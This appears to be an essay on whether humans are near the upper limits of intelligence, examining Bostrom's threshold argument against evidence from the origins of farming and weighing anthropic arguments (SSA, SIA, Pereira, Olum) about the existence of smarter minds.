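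But a small change in the brain might produce a large change in what it can do. Bostrom writes that "relatively minor changes in brain size and neurological organization" led to a great leap in cognitive ability. The premise holds if that leap was the sum of many small gains. If a single change in wiring produced most of it, the first species to build a civilisation could have exceeded the minimum intelligence needed by almost as much as the leap itself, and the excess would not be visible in its skulls.

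### Farming and the end of the ice age

The history of farming is the main evidence against the idea that civilisation followed soon after our ancestors became intelligent enough to build one. *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies* (Larson, Piperno and colleagues, 2014) lists at least 11 regions where people independently domesticated plants or animals. *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (Matranga) uses a stricter list of seven, including Mexico, the Andes, the Fertile Crescent, sub-Saharan Africa and North China. *Chinese scientists trace local origins of early millet farmers in northern China* (Chen, 2026) reports genetic evidence that the early millet farmers there came from the local population and not from a large influx of farmers.

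A new level of intelligence is a poor explanation for this pattern. Gene variants spread by inheritance, and the people of Mexico, north China and the Sahel had lived apart for too long for a new one to have reached them all in time. It would be a remarkable coincidence if each population had separately evolved the same improvement within a few thousand years. More probably, the common ancestors of all these farmers were already clever enough. If so, humans passed the floor more than 50,000 years ago, before the ancestors of the Eurasian farmers left Africa.

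The climate changed around 12,000 years ago. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, argue that nobody could have developed farming during the last glacial period. Plants grew more slowly because the air held only about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with 250 at the start of the present warm period. Large areas were very dry. Worst of all, the climate was unstable. Sea temperatures off California swung by about 8°C, compared with about 2°C since, and some shifts took only a decade or two. Floods and droughts that now come once a century might have come once a decade.

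The Natufians of the eastern Mediterranean are a small test of this explanation. They settled in villages and gathered wild wheat and barley while the climate was warm. When the cold returned for about a thousand years, they went back to moving from place to place. Later people in the region began to domesticate the same plants after the climate stabilised about 11,600 years ago. Intelligence is very unlikely to have fallen and risen again in so short a time.

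More recent archaeology shows a looser match between the end of the ice age and the start of farming. Larson and colleagues find two main periods of domestication, one from 12,000 to 9,000 years ago and another from 7,000 to 4,000 years ago, so several regions began thousands of years after the ice age ended. *Let's go fishing* describes evidence that people were already cultivating wild cereals before it ended. Progress could also be slow. *The story of maize, written in bones* (Guarino, 2026) reports that people began domesticating maize more than 9,000 years ago but did not make it a staple until about 4,000 years ago.

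Matranga also notes that people had lived near the equator for tens of thousands of years, in climates much like the later ones, without farming. He proposes that stronger seasons were the trigger, because they pushed people to settle down and store food for the lean months. He finds that an extra 8°C of difference between summer and winter is associated with adopting farming at least 1,000 years earlier. A study reported in Cosmos' *Agriculture arose from surplus, not hunger* finds instead that local conditions were improving in every known centre of domestication when it began there. Both explanations allow farming to start at different times in different places without people having become cleverer.

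Defenders of Bostrom's argument can accept all of this, because the delay was short compared with the length of human evolution. The last glacial period lasted about 100,000 years, from about 115,000 to 12,000 years ago. *The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes* puts the split between the human and chimpanzee lineages at about 7 million years ago, which makes the delay 1.4% of the time since. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* puts it at 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago, which raises the figure to between 1.6% and 1.8%.

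These percentages measure time, but what matters is how much intelligence could have risen during the delay. Gingerich's long-run average is 4.16 standard deviations of brain size per million years, or about 0.42 per 100,000 years. Growth was uneven, however, and if nearly all of it happened during his two growth periods, which together lasted about 1.2 million years, the rate during those periods was about 1.1 standard deviations per 100,000 years. A standard deviation is 15 points on the usual IQ scale, so if intelligence rose by as many standard deviations as brain size, the delay would have put humans between 6 and 17 points above the floor. That is a large difference between two people but probably a small part of the distance between humans and chimpanzees. Equating the two rates is a guess, so these figures show only the rough size of the effect.

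### The previous warm period

If the glacial climate was the only obstacle to farming, people could have started before the last ice age, in the warm period that began about 130,000 years ago. Nobody has found signs that they did. Farming began in at least 11 regions within about 8,000 years of the end of the last ice age, so something relevant must have been different in the earlier warm period.

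Richerson and colleagues think people then were very likely not yet capable of developing farming, mentally or culturally. That would support Bostrom, because it would mean our ancestors passed the floor during the last glacial period or not long before. But Richerson and colleagues also mention evidence that earlier warm periods were shorter or less stable than the present one. Some climate records show a stable stretch of about 10,000 years at that time, but others show large swings.

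Even if the climate was stable for a long period around 130,000 years ago, the absence of farming then would not prove that people lacked the intelligence to invent it. In most of western North America, people lived by hunting and gathering until Europeans arrived, although much of the land seems well suited to farming. They belonged to the same species as the farmers of Mexico and had a good climate for more than 11,000 years. A population can therefore go that long without inventing farming for reasons other than low intelligence. The absence of farming everywhere is harder to explain in this way, but there were probably fewer people 130,000 years ago, with less accumulated knowledge.

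### Knowledge that builds up

Cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to the knowledge it inherits, can transform what people are able to do without any genetic change. Civilisation might therefore have been delayed by a lack of accumulated knowledge rather than a lack of intelligence. A less intelligent species might also have built one given more time, in which case the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation is lower than the human example suggests.

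A simple model shows when this matters. Suppose each generation adds g units of knowledge and loses a fraction λ of what it has. Knowledge then levels off at g/λ, where gains and losses balance. If farming needs 100 units, a species that levels off at 99 will never farm, however long it waits. One that levels off at 101 will get there, and the number of generations it takes, starting from nothing, is about

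(1/λ) × ln(101 / (101 − 100))

If each generation loses 1% of its knowledge, the wait is about 460 generations, or 11,500 years. If it loses 0.1%, the wait is about 115,000 years, during which brain size would rise by about half a standard deviation at Gingerich's average rate.

The model's numbers are invented, but it shows that there can be a sharp minimum level of intelligence for building a civilisation even when culture accumulates over generations. Intelligence affects how much people discover and how well they pass it on, so a small difference can determine whether a species ever develops farming. Bostrom's argument would be seriously weakened only if culture took about a million years to build up while brains kept improving.

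Culture may also have changed how fast brains evolved. Püschel and colleagues say the accelerating brain growth they found is consistent with a feedback loop in which larger brains and richer culture favoured each other. If so, our ancestors gained more during the wait than the average rate implies. Miles thinks instead that culture removes the advantage of being cleverer. If he is right, r falls to about zero once that happens, and the wait adds almost nothing.

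### The ablest people

A species' average intelligence may matter less than that of its ablest members, since everyone else can copy one person's invention. If intelligence follows a bell curve, about one person in a population of 10,000 should be at least 3.7 standard deviations above the average, and about one in a population of 10 million should be at least 5.2 above it. Growth from the smaller population to the larger would then raise the level of the ablest person by about 1.5 standard deviations, or 22 IQ points, with no change in the average. If civilisation depends on such people, our ancestors may have been held back by their small numbers.

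Richerson and colleagues doubt that a slow build-up of population explains the timing of farming. Populations quickly grow to the limit of their food supply, and people with modern abilities had at least 30,000 years to do so before farming began. It is also unclear that farming depended on exceptional people, and calculus is a more convincing example of something that did. Wild cereals scatter their seeds when ripe, while domesticated ones hold on to them. Larson and colleagues explain that farmers probably caused this change unintentionally, because harvesting with sickles favours plants whose seeds stay attached.

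Ordinary people matter even for inventions that only a genius could make, because an idea is lost if nobody else can learn it and teach it. In the model above, exceptional people raise g while everyone else keeps λ low. The objection does make "barely" less exact. The cleverest humans may be just clever enough to invent the things civilisation needs, while the average person is only clever enough to use and maintain them.

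### Language as a single step

*How Smart Are Humans?* credits most of the human lead over other primates to language, and suggests that only humans are born with the ability to combine words into complex sentences. It adds, as admitted speculation, that orangutans with language might well have eventually outcompeted humans without it. This would be hard to test. Genie, a girl who spent her first 13 years in isolation, had an estimated mental age of between 5 and 8 when she was 14, but she had also been severely abused, so her case can't show how much of the delay came from lacking language.

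If language did arrive in one step, it threatens Bostrom's argument more than climate does. It would be the rare large step in the table, and humans might have been well above the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation as soon as they could speak. If the gain also cannot be repeated, humans are comfortably clever enough for civilisation and have no comparable step left to take.

A commenter replies that humans probably have a relatively primitive version of whatever gave them their advantage, because otherwise our ancestors would have built a civilisation sooner. Language, for example, could be far from the best way to share knowledge, even if no other animal has it. A student needs years to learn what an accomplished person knows, whereas copying that person's mind would transfer everything at once.

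The copying example is convincing about the physical limit on intelligence, but it involves minds that nobody could build from neurons as we know them. The general claim is weaker. It assumes that language comes in better and worse versions, and that our ancestors began to advance rapidly as soon as theirs was good enough. The first assumption is wrong if language arrived complete, and the second is wrong if climate caused the delay. Language may also have limited what people could express without limiting how fast they thought or how much they remembered, and evolution or medicine could still improve those. Whether the brain's algorithms are already close to the best possible, which the same post also discusses, is a question about computation, not about the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation.

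### A floor says little about the ceiling

If Bostrom is right, humans are barely intelligent enough to build a civilisation. Technically Exists concludes that we are far below the physical maximum, but this also requires the premise that the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation is unlikely to be the maximum possible. Chalmers and McDermott share that premise. Like Chalmers's argument from coincidence, it is less secure for the biological and evolutionary maximums.

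The first species to build a civilisation would probably be just above the minimum intelligence needed to do so, whether evolution on its planet could produce minds far beyond that minimum or only slightly beyond it. Its members therefore could not tell from their own position how much further evolution could go. Miles could accept Bostrom's remark in full and still maintain that evolution will produce nothing cleverer than us.

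Bostrom's argument does rule out the possibility that the ceiling is far above the floor and humans have nearly reached it. In the earlier calculation, a low ceiling had a credence of 5%, and humans had a 1% chance of being near the top if the ceiling was high, for a total of 5.95%. If the ceiling is low, humans must be near the floor, because intelligence cannot go much higher. Suppose they are 90% likely to be near the floor if the ceiling is high and they are not close to it. Learning for certain that humans are near the floor would then lower the probability that they are near the top from 5.95% to about 5.6%.

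## What finding ourselves human says about smarter minds

Another argument relies only on the fact that we are human, not on the order of events on Earth as the threshold argument does. If almost all the minds that ever exist were far smarter than ours, we would be unlikely to find ourselves human. So perhaps smarter minds are rare, and perhaps that is because they cannot exist.

The argument depends on the *reference class*, the set of observers we compare ourselves to. Here it contains every conscious being that ever exists anywhere, including animals, aliens and conscious machines. Narrower classes can give different answers.

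### Leslie's emeralds

*An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (Pereira, 2017) quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher John Leslie. Under the experiment's plan, three people each receive an emerald, and several centuries later five thousand others each receive one. You have an emerald and know the plan, but you don't know which century you live in. If everyone with an emerald bets on the later century, five thousand people win and three lose. You should therefore put the probability that you live in the later century at 5,000/5,003, or 99.94%.

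If everyone bet on the earlier century, three people would win and five thousand would lose. This remains true even though, if this is the earlier century, the five thousand don't exist yet and you could not be one of them.

The rule behind the bet is the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), that one should reason as if one were chosen at random from all actual observers in one's reference class. It does not require that we were actually selected at random. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, imagine a professor who writes a program to analyse the memories of whoever uses it. If the universe contains N observers, the professor cannot predict which of them the user will be, so gives each a probability of 1/N.

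In Leslie's version, we know how many people there will be. Suppose instead that a fair coin decides the number. If it lands heads, only the first three people ever exist. If it lands tails, the five thousand also exist later, but nobody else does. You know all this, then learn that you live in the earlier century. How probable is it that the coin landed heads?

Under SSA, heads has a probability of 1/2 before you learn which century you live in. You were certain to live in the earlier century if the coin landed heads, but had only a 3/5,003 chance if it landed tails. By Bayes' rule, the probability of heads rises to 1/(1 + 3/5,003), or 99.94%.

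The main alternative to SSA is the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), under which your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to their number. Tails produces 5,003 people and heads produces three, so before you learn which century you live in, the odds are 5,003 to 3 in favour of tails. Learning that you live in the earlier century then favours heads by the same ratio, which brings the probability of heads back to 50%.

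Counting winners and losers, as Leslie does, seems to support SIA here. In a thousand runs of the experiment, about five hundred coins would land heads. Each run would put three people in the earlier century, so about half of those three thousand people would live in a heads run. SSA gives the same answer if all the runs really happen, because the reference class then includes the people in all of them. The two rules disagree only when there is a single toss, because one of the two outcomes then never happens, and a follower of SSA sees no reason to count people who would have existed if it had. The universe is like the single toss, since as far as we know it has only one history.

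### Pereira's argument

Pereira uses this kind of reasoning to argue that people will probably never create AI that is superintelligent by Chalmers's definition. He starts with the difficulty that if we were random conscious beings, we should not expect to be human. Many animals are probably conscious to some degree, and they greatly outnumber us even if we count only mammals.

Pereira's solution is to measure the amount of consciousness instead of counting individuals. Bostrom had already proposed a version of SSA that samples *observer-moments*, short stretches of an observer's experience, so a mind that lasts 80 years counts for more than one that lasts a fraction of a second. Pereira also weights each moment by the size of the mind having it, so a moment of human experience counts for more than a moment of a mouse's. He calls this the Super-Strong Self-Sampling Assumption. He compares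 it to the Earth's surface, where water is more typical than land even though there are more countries than oceans.

Another advantage of the size-weighted rule is that it avoids a sharp cutoff. If every conscious being counts equally, a creature with a barely detectable trace of consciousness counts as much as a person, while a creature with slightly less counts for nothing. To use the rule, we would need a measure of how much consciousness a mind has, and Pereira suggests something like Φ, a quantity from the integrated information theory of consciousness. He admits that it is an open question whether human minds are large enough to make up for their small numbers.

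The argument itself has three premises:

1. If people create one superintelligent AI, many will follow.
2. If many exist, they will account for most of the consciousness there ever is.
3. By the size-weighted rule, they probably do not account for most of it, since our own minds would then be extremely untypical.

He concludes that we will probably not create such an AI. He adds that this makes human-level AI less likely too, just as learning that a road is less than 100 miles long makes it less likely to be at least 10 miles long. He allows that the probability of human-level AI could still be above 50%.

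In most of his replies to objections, he defends the first two premises. If people built only one superintelligent AI and kept enlarging it, the first premise would be false, but that single mind could still contain most of the consciousness that ever exists. If a few such machines lived peacefully alongside us, they would probably outlast us.

A more serious possibility is that future computers will use their power to simulate people like us, which would make human-sized minds common again. Pereira replies that no computer can simulate, in real time, a world as complex as the one that contains it. It could not even simulate its own room, because the room contains the computer. But a simulation needs only the people and a rough version of their surroundings. He grants that such a simulation could hold more conscious beings than the world that runs it, but he thinks their surroundings would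 be poorer than ours. How much computing power goes to human-sized minds would then depend on what the computers' owners wanted.

Pereira considers an objection to the second premise, the philosopher John Searle's argument that digital computers cannot be conscious. Searle imagines a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following English instructions for handling the symbols. The man understands no Chinese, and Searle says a computer understands no more than the man does. Pereira answers that a single neuron understands nothing either, yet a brain made of neurons is conscious. Searle also accepts that the brain is a machine of some kind, so even if he is right about digital computers, engineers might build a conscious machine in another way.

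Another, more basic objection is that we could not have been anyone else, any more than a sheep could have been a cow. Pereira says he needs only the claim that it is sensible to reason *as if* we were random observers. Suppose 95% of people carry one variant of a gene that slightly affects colour vision, and 5% carry another. Someone who has not been tested should think there is a 95% chance that they carry the common one. It would be strange to refuse to assign any probability on the grounds that people simply are who they are.

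### Putting numbers on it

According to Sandberg, in *Observer selection effects*, about 100 billion (10^11) people have lived so far. Consider two hypotheses about all the conscious beings that ever exist. Under *humans only*, there are 10^11 of them, all at the human level. Under *smarter majority*, there are also 10^14 smarter ones. That is a modest number for a long future. Sandberg estimates that 1.75 × 10^16 more people would live if humanity survived for a billion years, and about 10^29 if it settled the Earthlike planets of the Milky Way.

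We assign each hypothesis a prior probability of 50%. An observer is certain to be at the human level under *humans only*, but has a 10^11/(10^11 + 10^14), or 1/1,001, chance of being at that level under *smarter majority*. Under SSA, the probability of *humans only* therefore rises to 1/(1 + 1/1,001), or about 99.9%. Under SIA, *smarter majority* starts with an advantage of 1,001 to 1 because it contains 1,001 times as many observers. Learning that we are human cancels this advantage and returns both hypotheses to 50%.

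| Smarter minds on the rival hypothesis | Chance of being human if it is true | *Humans only* under SSA | *Humans only* under SIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^9 | 99% | 50.2% | 50% |
| 10^11 | 50% | 66.7% | 50% |
| 10^12 | 9.1% | 91.7% | 50% |
| 10^14 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 50% |

Garriga and Vilenkin (2007), in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse*, derived the same cancellation for the imaginary Jovians of the counting argument. SSA has no such cancellation, so it lets us dismiss the Jovians without looking for them. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, calculates that if we started with even odds that 10^12 Jovians are alive today, reasoning as a random observer in the solar system would cut the probability that they exist to less than 1%.

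SIA has an awkward consequence too, because it favours universes with many observers before anyone has looked for other life. Brewer and colleagues show this with full non-indexical conditioning, a rule that behaves much like SIA here. Suppose we know so little about the chance of life arising on a suitable planet that we treat every power of ten as equally probable, down to some tiny minimum. A follower of the rule would become 99.9% sure, merely from existing, that the chance is above one in a thousand, and so almost certain that the Milky Way is full of planets with life. Philosophers call someone who reasons this way a presumptuous philosopher.

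The 99.9% figure also depends heavily on the choice of hypotheses. Humans make up 100% of all observers under one and 0.1% under the other, and no share in between is considered. Brewer and colleagues allow for every possible share in an example about a woman who was born in Wales but knows nothing about the populations of Wales and the United States. If she treats every possible Welsh share of their combined population as equally probable, being born in Wales raises the probability that Wales has the larger population from 1/2 to only 3/4. If we treat every possible human share of all observers in the same way, being human raises the probability that humans are the majority by the same amount. Brewer and colleagues therefore describe being a conscious human as only weak evidence that humans make up a large share of conscious beings.

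### Animals and aliens

The calculation so far omits animals, which belong in the reference class if they are conscious. Suppose 10^17 conscious animals ever live under either hypothesis, a million for every human. If every individual counts equally, the chance of being human is about one in a million whether or not the smarter minds exist, because adding 10^14 minds to 10^17 hardly changes the total. SSA then raises *humans only* from 50% to only 50.02%.

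The size-weighted rule greatly changes this result. If an animal's mind is a millionth the size of a human's and a smarter mind is a thousand times the size, the animals count as 10^11 human minds and the smarter minds as 10^17. Being human is then about 500,000 times more probable on *humans only*, and the probability of *humans only* rises to 99.9998%. In this example, nearly all the force of Pereira's argument comes from the weighting.

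He adopts the weighting largely because being human would otherwise be a fluke. But a fluke that is equally improbable on both hypotheses is not evidence for either, so we don't have to change how we count. The water analogy and the smooth transition from no consciousness to a little are better reasons for the weighting. They make it reasonable but are too weak to support odds of 500,000 to 1.

Aliens also weaken the argument. Suppose a billion other civilisations each contain 10^11 human-level observers and no smarter minds. Whether people on Earth create 10^14 smarter minds then changes the chance of being at the human level by only about one part in a million. So SSA provides almost no evidence about what will happen on Earth if we already know what happens everywhere else. Pereira accepts that his argument is about the universe as a whole. It implies that civilisations like ours rarely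 fill the universe with superintelligent machines, but it bears on our own future only if we have reason to think our civilisation is like the others.

### Impossible or only rare

Smarter minds could be scarce without being impossible. Suppose they are either impossible, possible but rare, or possible and common, and give each hypothesis a prior probability of one-third. "Rare" means there are far fewer of them than of us, and "common" means there are 10^14 of them. This again leaves out animals to keep the numbers simple.

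An observer is certain to be human if smarter minds are impossible and almost certain to be human if they are rare. If they are common, the chance of being human is 1/1,001. SSA therefore reduces the probability that smarter minds are common from one-third to about 0.05% and raises the other two hypotheses from one-third to just under 50% each. The probability that smarter minds are impossible is still far below the 99.9% that the same method gave *humans only*.

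Assuming even more smarter minds on the common hypothesis would not help. With 10^100 of them, SSA would eliminate that hypothesis more thoroughly, but impossibility would still stop at one-half. If p is the prior probability that smarter minds are impossible and r is the prior probability that they are possible but rare, impossibility ends up at about

p / (p + r)

This is 10% if p is 5% and r is 45%, and 50% if both are 5%. The result depends on our prior probability that smarter minds are possible but rare, and being human gives us no evidence about that. Under SIA, all three hypotheses keep their prior probabilities.

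The calculation also depends on which ceiling makes smarter minds impossible, because those minds could be evolved animals, redesigned brains or conscious machines. A low evolutionary ceiling would explain why no smarter species evolve, but not why civilisations don't build smarter machines. Impossibility alone could explain the scarcity of all these minds only if humans were near the physical ceiling. Chalmers's argument from coincidence is strongest against that idea, so p should be small. If p is 0.1% and r is 50%, the probability of impossibility rises only to about 0.2%.

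### Other reasons for the scarcity

Perhaps civilisations usually die out before they can build smarter minds. In the related Doomsday argument, our place in the order of human births is evidence that humanity will end early. Sandberg compares this to estimating wartime tank production from serial numbers. If the only tank you have captured is number 217, it is probably not among the very first or very last built, and a simple estimate of the total is about 433. If we are likewise halfway through all human births, about 100 billion people are still to come. A stable population of 9 billion with lifespans of 100 years would produce that many in about 1,100 years.

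SIA also cancels the Doomsday argument, because a longer history contains more people we might have been. Early extinction would explain why we are human only if civilisations everywhere normally died out early. If only Earth's did, smarter minds elsewhere could still outnumber us.

Smarter machines may instead be common but not conscious. They would then fall outside the reference class, so it would be no surprise that we aren't among them. An undated forum post, *The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious*, proposes this explanation, although its author calls the idea a musing and is more inclined to doubt this way of reasoning altogether. Pereira treats unconscious machines as an objection to his second premise. But if his rule is sound, finding ourselves human is also evidence that smarter machines will be unconscious, because it makes every hypothesis with few smarter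 conscious minds more probable.

A commenter on the post compares two universes. In universe A, 10^11 humans build an AI that kills them and multiplies into 10^50 conscious entities. Universe B has the same history, except that the machines are not conscious. Someone who starts with even odds and reasons by SSA will conclude from being human that the odds against A are about 10^39 to 1. The commenter finds this wildly overconfident because half of all humans would be wrong if both universes existed. This is the same argument as the one from repeated runs of the emerald experiment, and a follower of SSA can again reply that only one of the universes is real.

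Smarter conscious minds might also be few. A civilisation could build one enormous mind instead of billions of separate ones, or choose to build none. A single enormous mind would explain why we find ourselves human only if we count every individual equally, rather than weighting minds by size.

The table shows how SSA redistributes credence among these explanations when every individual counts equally. The starting figures are invented, and the last hypothesis again includes 10^14 smarter minds.

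| Hypothesis | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smarter minds are impossible | 5% | 7% |
| Civilisations die out before building them | 30% | 43% |
| They are common but not conscious | 20% | 29% |
| They are conscious but few | 15% | 21% |
| They are conscious and common | 30% | 0.04% |

The first four hypotheses make being human almost equally likely, so finding ourselves human barely changes their relative probabilities. We need other evidence to decide between them, such as how often civilisations survive or what makes a system conscious. The possibility that machines are unconscious matters most for the physical ceiling on intelligence, because machines far more intelligent than any human could then fill the universe and we would still find ourselves human.

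### A failed prediction

We can test SSA by checking its other predictions. Olum's *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* applies it to the size of civilisations. The paper starts from inflation, the leading theory of the early universe, which suggests that the universe is infinite. If so, civilisations of every possible size should exist somewhere, including some that began billions of years before ours and have spread across their galaxies.

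Our galaxy has about 10^11 stars, and perhaps 1% of them have planets suitable for settlement. If each of those 10^9 planets held 10^10 people, roughly the present population of the Earth, a galaxy-wide civilisation would have 10^19 members. Olum cautiously supposes that 90% of existing civilisations are small, like ours. Even then, only about one observer in 100 million belongs to a small one:

0.9 × 10^10 / (0.1 × 10^19) ≈ 10^−8

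So SSA predicts with near certainty that we live in a galaxy-wide civilisation, but we don't. The discrepancy could easily be larger, because some civilisations might spread to other galaxies or use far more of their stars' energy.

SSA implies that in a universe full of advanced minds, we should expect to be among them. Olum and Pereira both start from the fact that we are not. Pereira accepts SSA and concludes that such minds are scarce. Olum thinks there is a mistake somewhere, because large civilisations would have to be about a billion times rarer than small ones to remove the conflict. War, accidents and lack of interest might stop many civilisations from expanding, but he finds it hard to believe they stop all but one in a billion.

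He considers ten solutions, one of which directly involves smarter minds. An advanced civilisation might consist of a single individual, or one per planet, so that it contains few observers however far it spreads. But some civilisations might settle their galaxies and still have many individuals, and one in a billion doing so would be enough to bring the problem back. The solution he finds most reasonable combines several obstacles. If nine obstacles each stopped 90% of the civilisations that reached them, only one in a billion would get past them all.

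Ćirković, in *Too Early?*, replies that few civilisations have become large *so far*. The universe used to be more hostile to life: it had fewer of the heavy elements that make up planets like the Earth, and more gamma-ray bursts, explosions that could sterilise much of a galaxy. In his simple model, the probability that a small civilisation has become large by time t is

p(t) = p₀ × [1 − exp(−t/τ)]

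where p₀ is the eventual probability and τ is the time it takes for conditions to improve.

Delay alone would have to be extreme to solve the problem. With p₀ at 0.1, small civilisations contain half of all observers only if p(t) is about 10^−9, which makes τ about 100 million times t, or about 10^18 years for a galaxy 10 billion years old. Ćirković calls the model unrealistic and suggests adding several slow steps, such as the evolution of complex life and of intelligence. But those steps come before any civilisation exists, so they would make small civilisations rarer too and change the ratio of small to large much less.

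Another way to avoid the conclusion is to reject the whole method. In *Are We Typical?*, the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki say it is a "selection fallacy" to reason as if some process had selected us at random when we have no evidence of such a process. If noticing that one is human were a random draw from all the intelligent beings in the solar system, two human authors would count as two draws, and the evidence against Jovians would be far stronger than with one. That is absurd, because the second author's being human is not independent of the first's. *Against Self-Location* (2024) makes the more limited claim that if no way of assigning such probabilities is rationally compelling, we should be cautious about using them to make strong claims about reality. It exempts everyday cases, such as a driver who reasons as if drawn at random from all the drivers on a motorway.

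Olum answers that science needs some assumption of this kind. Suppose a theory gives the Higgs boson, a fundamental particle, a mass so low that accelerators should have produced it many times. In an infinite universe, some unlucky civilisation would still have failed to detect it. If we could just as well be that civilisation, failing to see the particle would never count against the theory, and neither would any other experiment. This is a good reason to expect our experiments to be typical of experiments like them, but a weaker reason to treat ourselves as random draws from all conscious beings, because physicists can judge whether a result was a fluke without knowing how many other kinds of minds exist.

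SIA avoids the conflict in the same way as before. Large civilisations increase the number of observers by the same factor by which they reduce the chance of belonging to a small one. But *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) points out that SIA favours a universe crowded with civilisations, and astronomers have found no sign of any. They have searched only a small part of the space in which signals might appear, so this conflict is milder than Olum's.

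The choice between Pereira's and Olum's conclusions depends on whether one is more confident that SSA applies to all conscious beings or that at least one civilisation in a billion fills its galaxy. Someone more confident of the second should stop applying SSA to all conscious beings, and therefore reject Pereira's argument.

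## How the choice of reference class changes the answer

Pereira treats us as random draws from all conscious beings, and other reference classes give other answers. In a more everyday sense, a reference class is a set of similar cases that supplies a *base rate*. For example, a builder can estimate how long a house will take from how long similar houses took. So choosing a reference class can mean deciding which minds we might have been, or which other products of evolution intelligence resembles.

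### Four sets of observers

This example uses the two hypotheses from the previous section. Under *humans only*, 10^11 humans ever live and nothing smarter does. Under *smarter majority*, 10^14 smarter minds also exist. We give each a prior probability of 50% and reason by SSA.

If the class is all conscious beings, each counting equally, the previous section's 10^17 animals keep *humans only* down to 50.02%.

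If the class is all beings able to ask whether they are the most intelligent possible, it excludes animals but still includes smarter minds. The evidence becomes much stronger because animals no longer dilute it, and the probability of *humans only* rises to 99.9%. Narrowing the class further, to beings who actually ask, can make the evidence weak again. A forum post, *The Meta-Anthropic Argument*, suggests that people wonder about their place among all observers mainly in the period soon after they invent science, before they have better ways to find out. Smarter minds may already know how intelligent a mind can be. If a billion humans ask and only one smarter mind in a million does, 91% of those who ask are human even under *smarter majority*, and the probability of *humans only* is only 52%.

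If the class is members of technological species, the answer depends on whether the smarter minds are evolved aliens or machines. Evolved aliens belong to the class, so being human is strong evidence against large numbers of them. Machines arguably belong to no species, in which case being human is no evidence about them. This class is therefore mainly relevant to the evolutionary ceiling. We could also count each species once, however many members it has. Being human would then be only mildly surprising even if half of all technological species were smarter than us, and the probability of *humans only* would rise to 67%. Similarly, Neal (2006) argues in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that the Doomsday argument reverses if we count intellectual communities instead of people, because there used to be many such communities and there is now only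 one.

If the reference class is humans only, we were certain to be human under either hypothesis, so being human is not evidence for either one. But using this class requires deciding who is human. Neal asks whether descendants with computers in their brains would count. If they do, being unenhanced is evidence that there will never be many of them. He thinks it ridiculous that an ethical judgement about who is human should change our beliefs about whether our descendants will settle the galaxy. It would be just as odd for that judgement to change our estimate of how far enhancement can go.

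| Reference class | Probability of *humans only* |
| --- | --- |
| All conscious beings, counted equally | 50.02% |
| Beings able to ask the question | 99.9% |
| Members of technological species, if the smarter minds are aliens | 99.9% |
| Members of technological species, if the smarter minds are machines | 50% |
| Humans only | 50% |

### A class that changes with what one knows

In *Observation Selection Theory*, Bostrom proposes that one person may use different reference classes at different times. His example is a machine that tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. On heads, it creates two people in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. On tails, it creates only the person with the black beard. Everyone created knows this setup, and spends an hour in the dark, then an hour with the lights on and a mirror. Bostrom asks how probable heads is once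 you see that your beard is black.

If each hour of a person's life counts as one observer-moment, the tails world contains two moments and the heads world contains four. In each world, someone sees a black beard in only one moment. If all moments belong to one reference class, seeing a black beard is twice as probable on tails as on heads, so the probability of heads falls to 1/3. Pereira's argument relies on the same shift in probability away from hypotheses with extra observers.

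Bostrom's alternative puts people who have just seen a black beard in their own reference class. Everyone in that class sees a black beard however the coin landed, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2.

This is awkward because, in the dark, the same person would have said that heads has a probability of 1/3 *if* their beard is black. When the light comes on and they see that it is black, they say 1/2 instead. Bostrom replies that they have also lost the information that they are currently in the dark hour, so the earlier judgement need not carry over. He claims only that this makes the switch permissible. Someone who prefers a single reference class for all observers can keep it and accept the consequences.

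A reference class can also be too narrow. Suppose two theories are equally likely. There are three people in both, but two have black beards in the first theory and only one does in the second. If you have a black beard, the probability of the first theory should rise from 1/2 to 2/3. But if your reference class includes only people whose experience is exactly like yours, everyone in it has a black beard in both theories, so your beard doesn't favor either one. In a large enough universe, a class this narrow would bring back the problem Olum illustrated with the Higgs boson, where no observation could count against any theory.

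The two theories about beards agree on how many people there are, but in the coin example the number depends on the toss. Bostrom finds that the choice of reference class causes problems when the number varies, and it varies by a factor of about a thousand between *humans only* and *smarter majority*. Being human would be more reliable evidence if we were choosing between two universes with the same number of minds, with most at our level in one and above our level in the other.

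Bostrom suspects that the choice of reference class will always be partly subjective, and he compares it to the choice of a prior. Neal rejects the comparison, arguing that a prior expresses beliefs about the world, while a reference class has no connection to any factual belief.

### Bostrom's test and Lacki's objection

Even if the choice of reference class is partly subjective, some conclusions depend on it less than others. In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, Bostrom proposes that an inference is scientifically solid to the extent that it holds for every class a reasonable person could choose. Astronomers' measurement of the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, does well by this standard. In a big enough universe some observers get a wrong reading by chance, but we can trust ours as long as our class is at least slightly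 wider than people exactly like us. The Doomsday argument does badly because its class has to include people of the far future, who may have different beliefs and concerns and perhaps technologically enhanced brains.

Bostrom adds that the Doomsday argument is more persuasive against a future full of people very like us than against a future full of descendants of any kind. The same should be true of smarter minds, because a reference class that includes people with slightly better memories is much easier to accept than one that includes minds as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. Being human is therefore better evidence against the existence of many slightly smarter minds than against the existence of many vastly smarter ones, although the vastly smarter ones matter more for estimating how high the ceilings on intelligence are.

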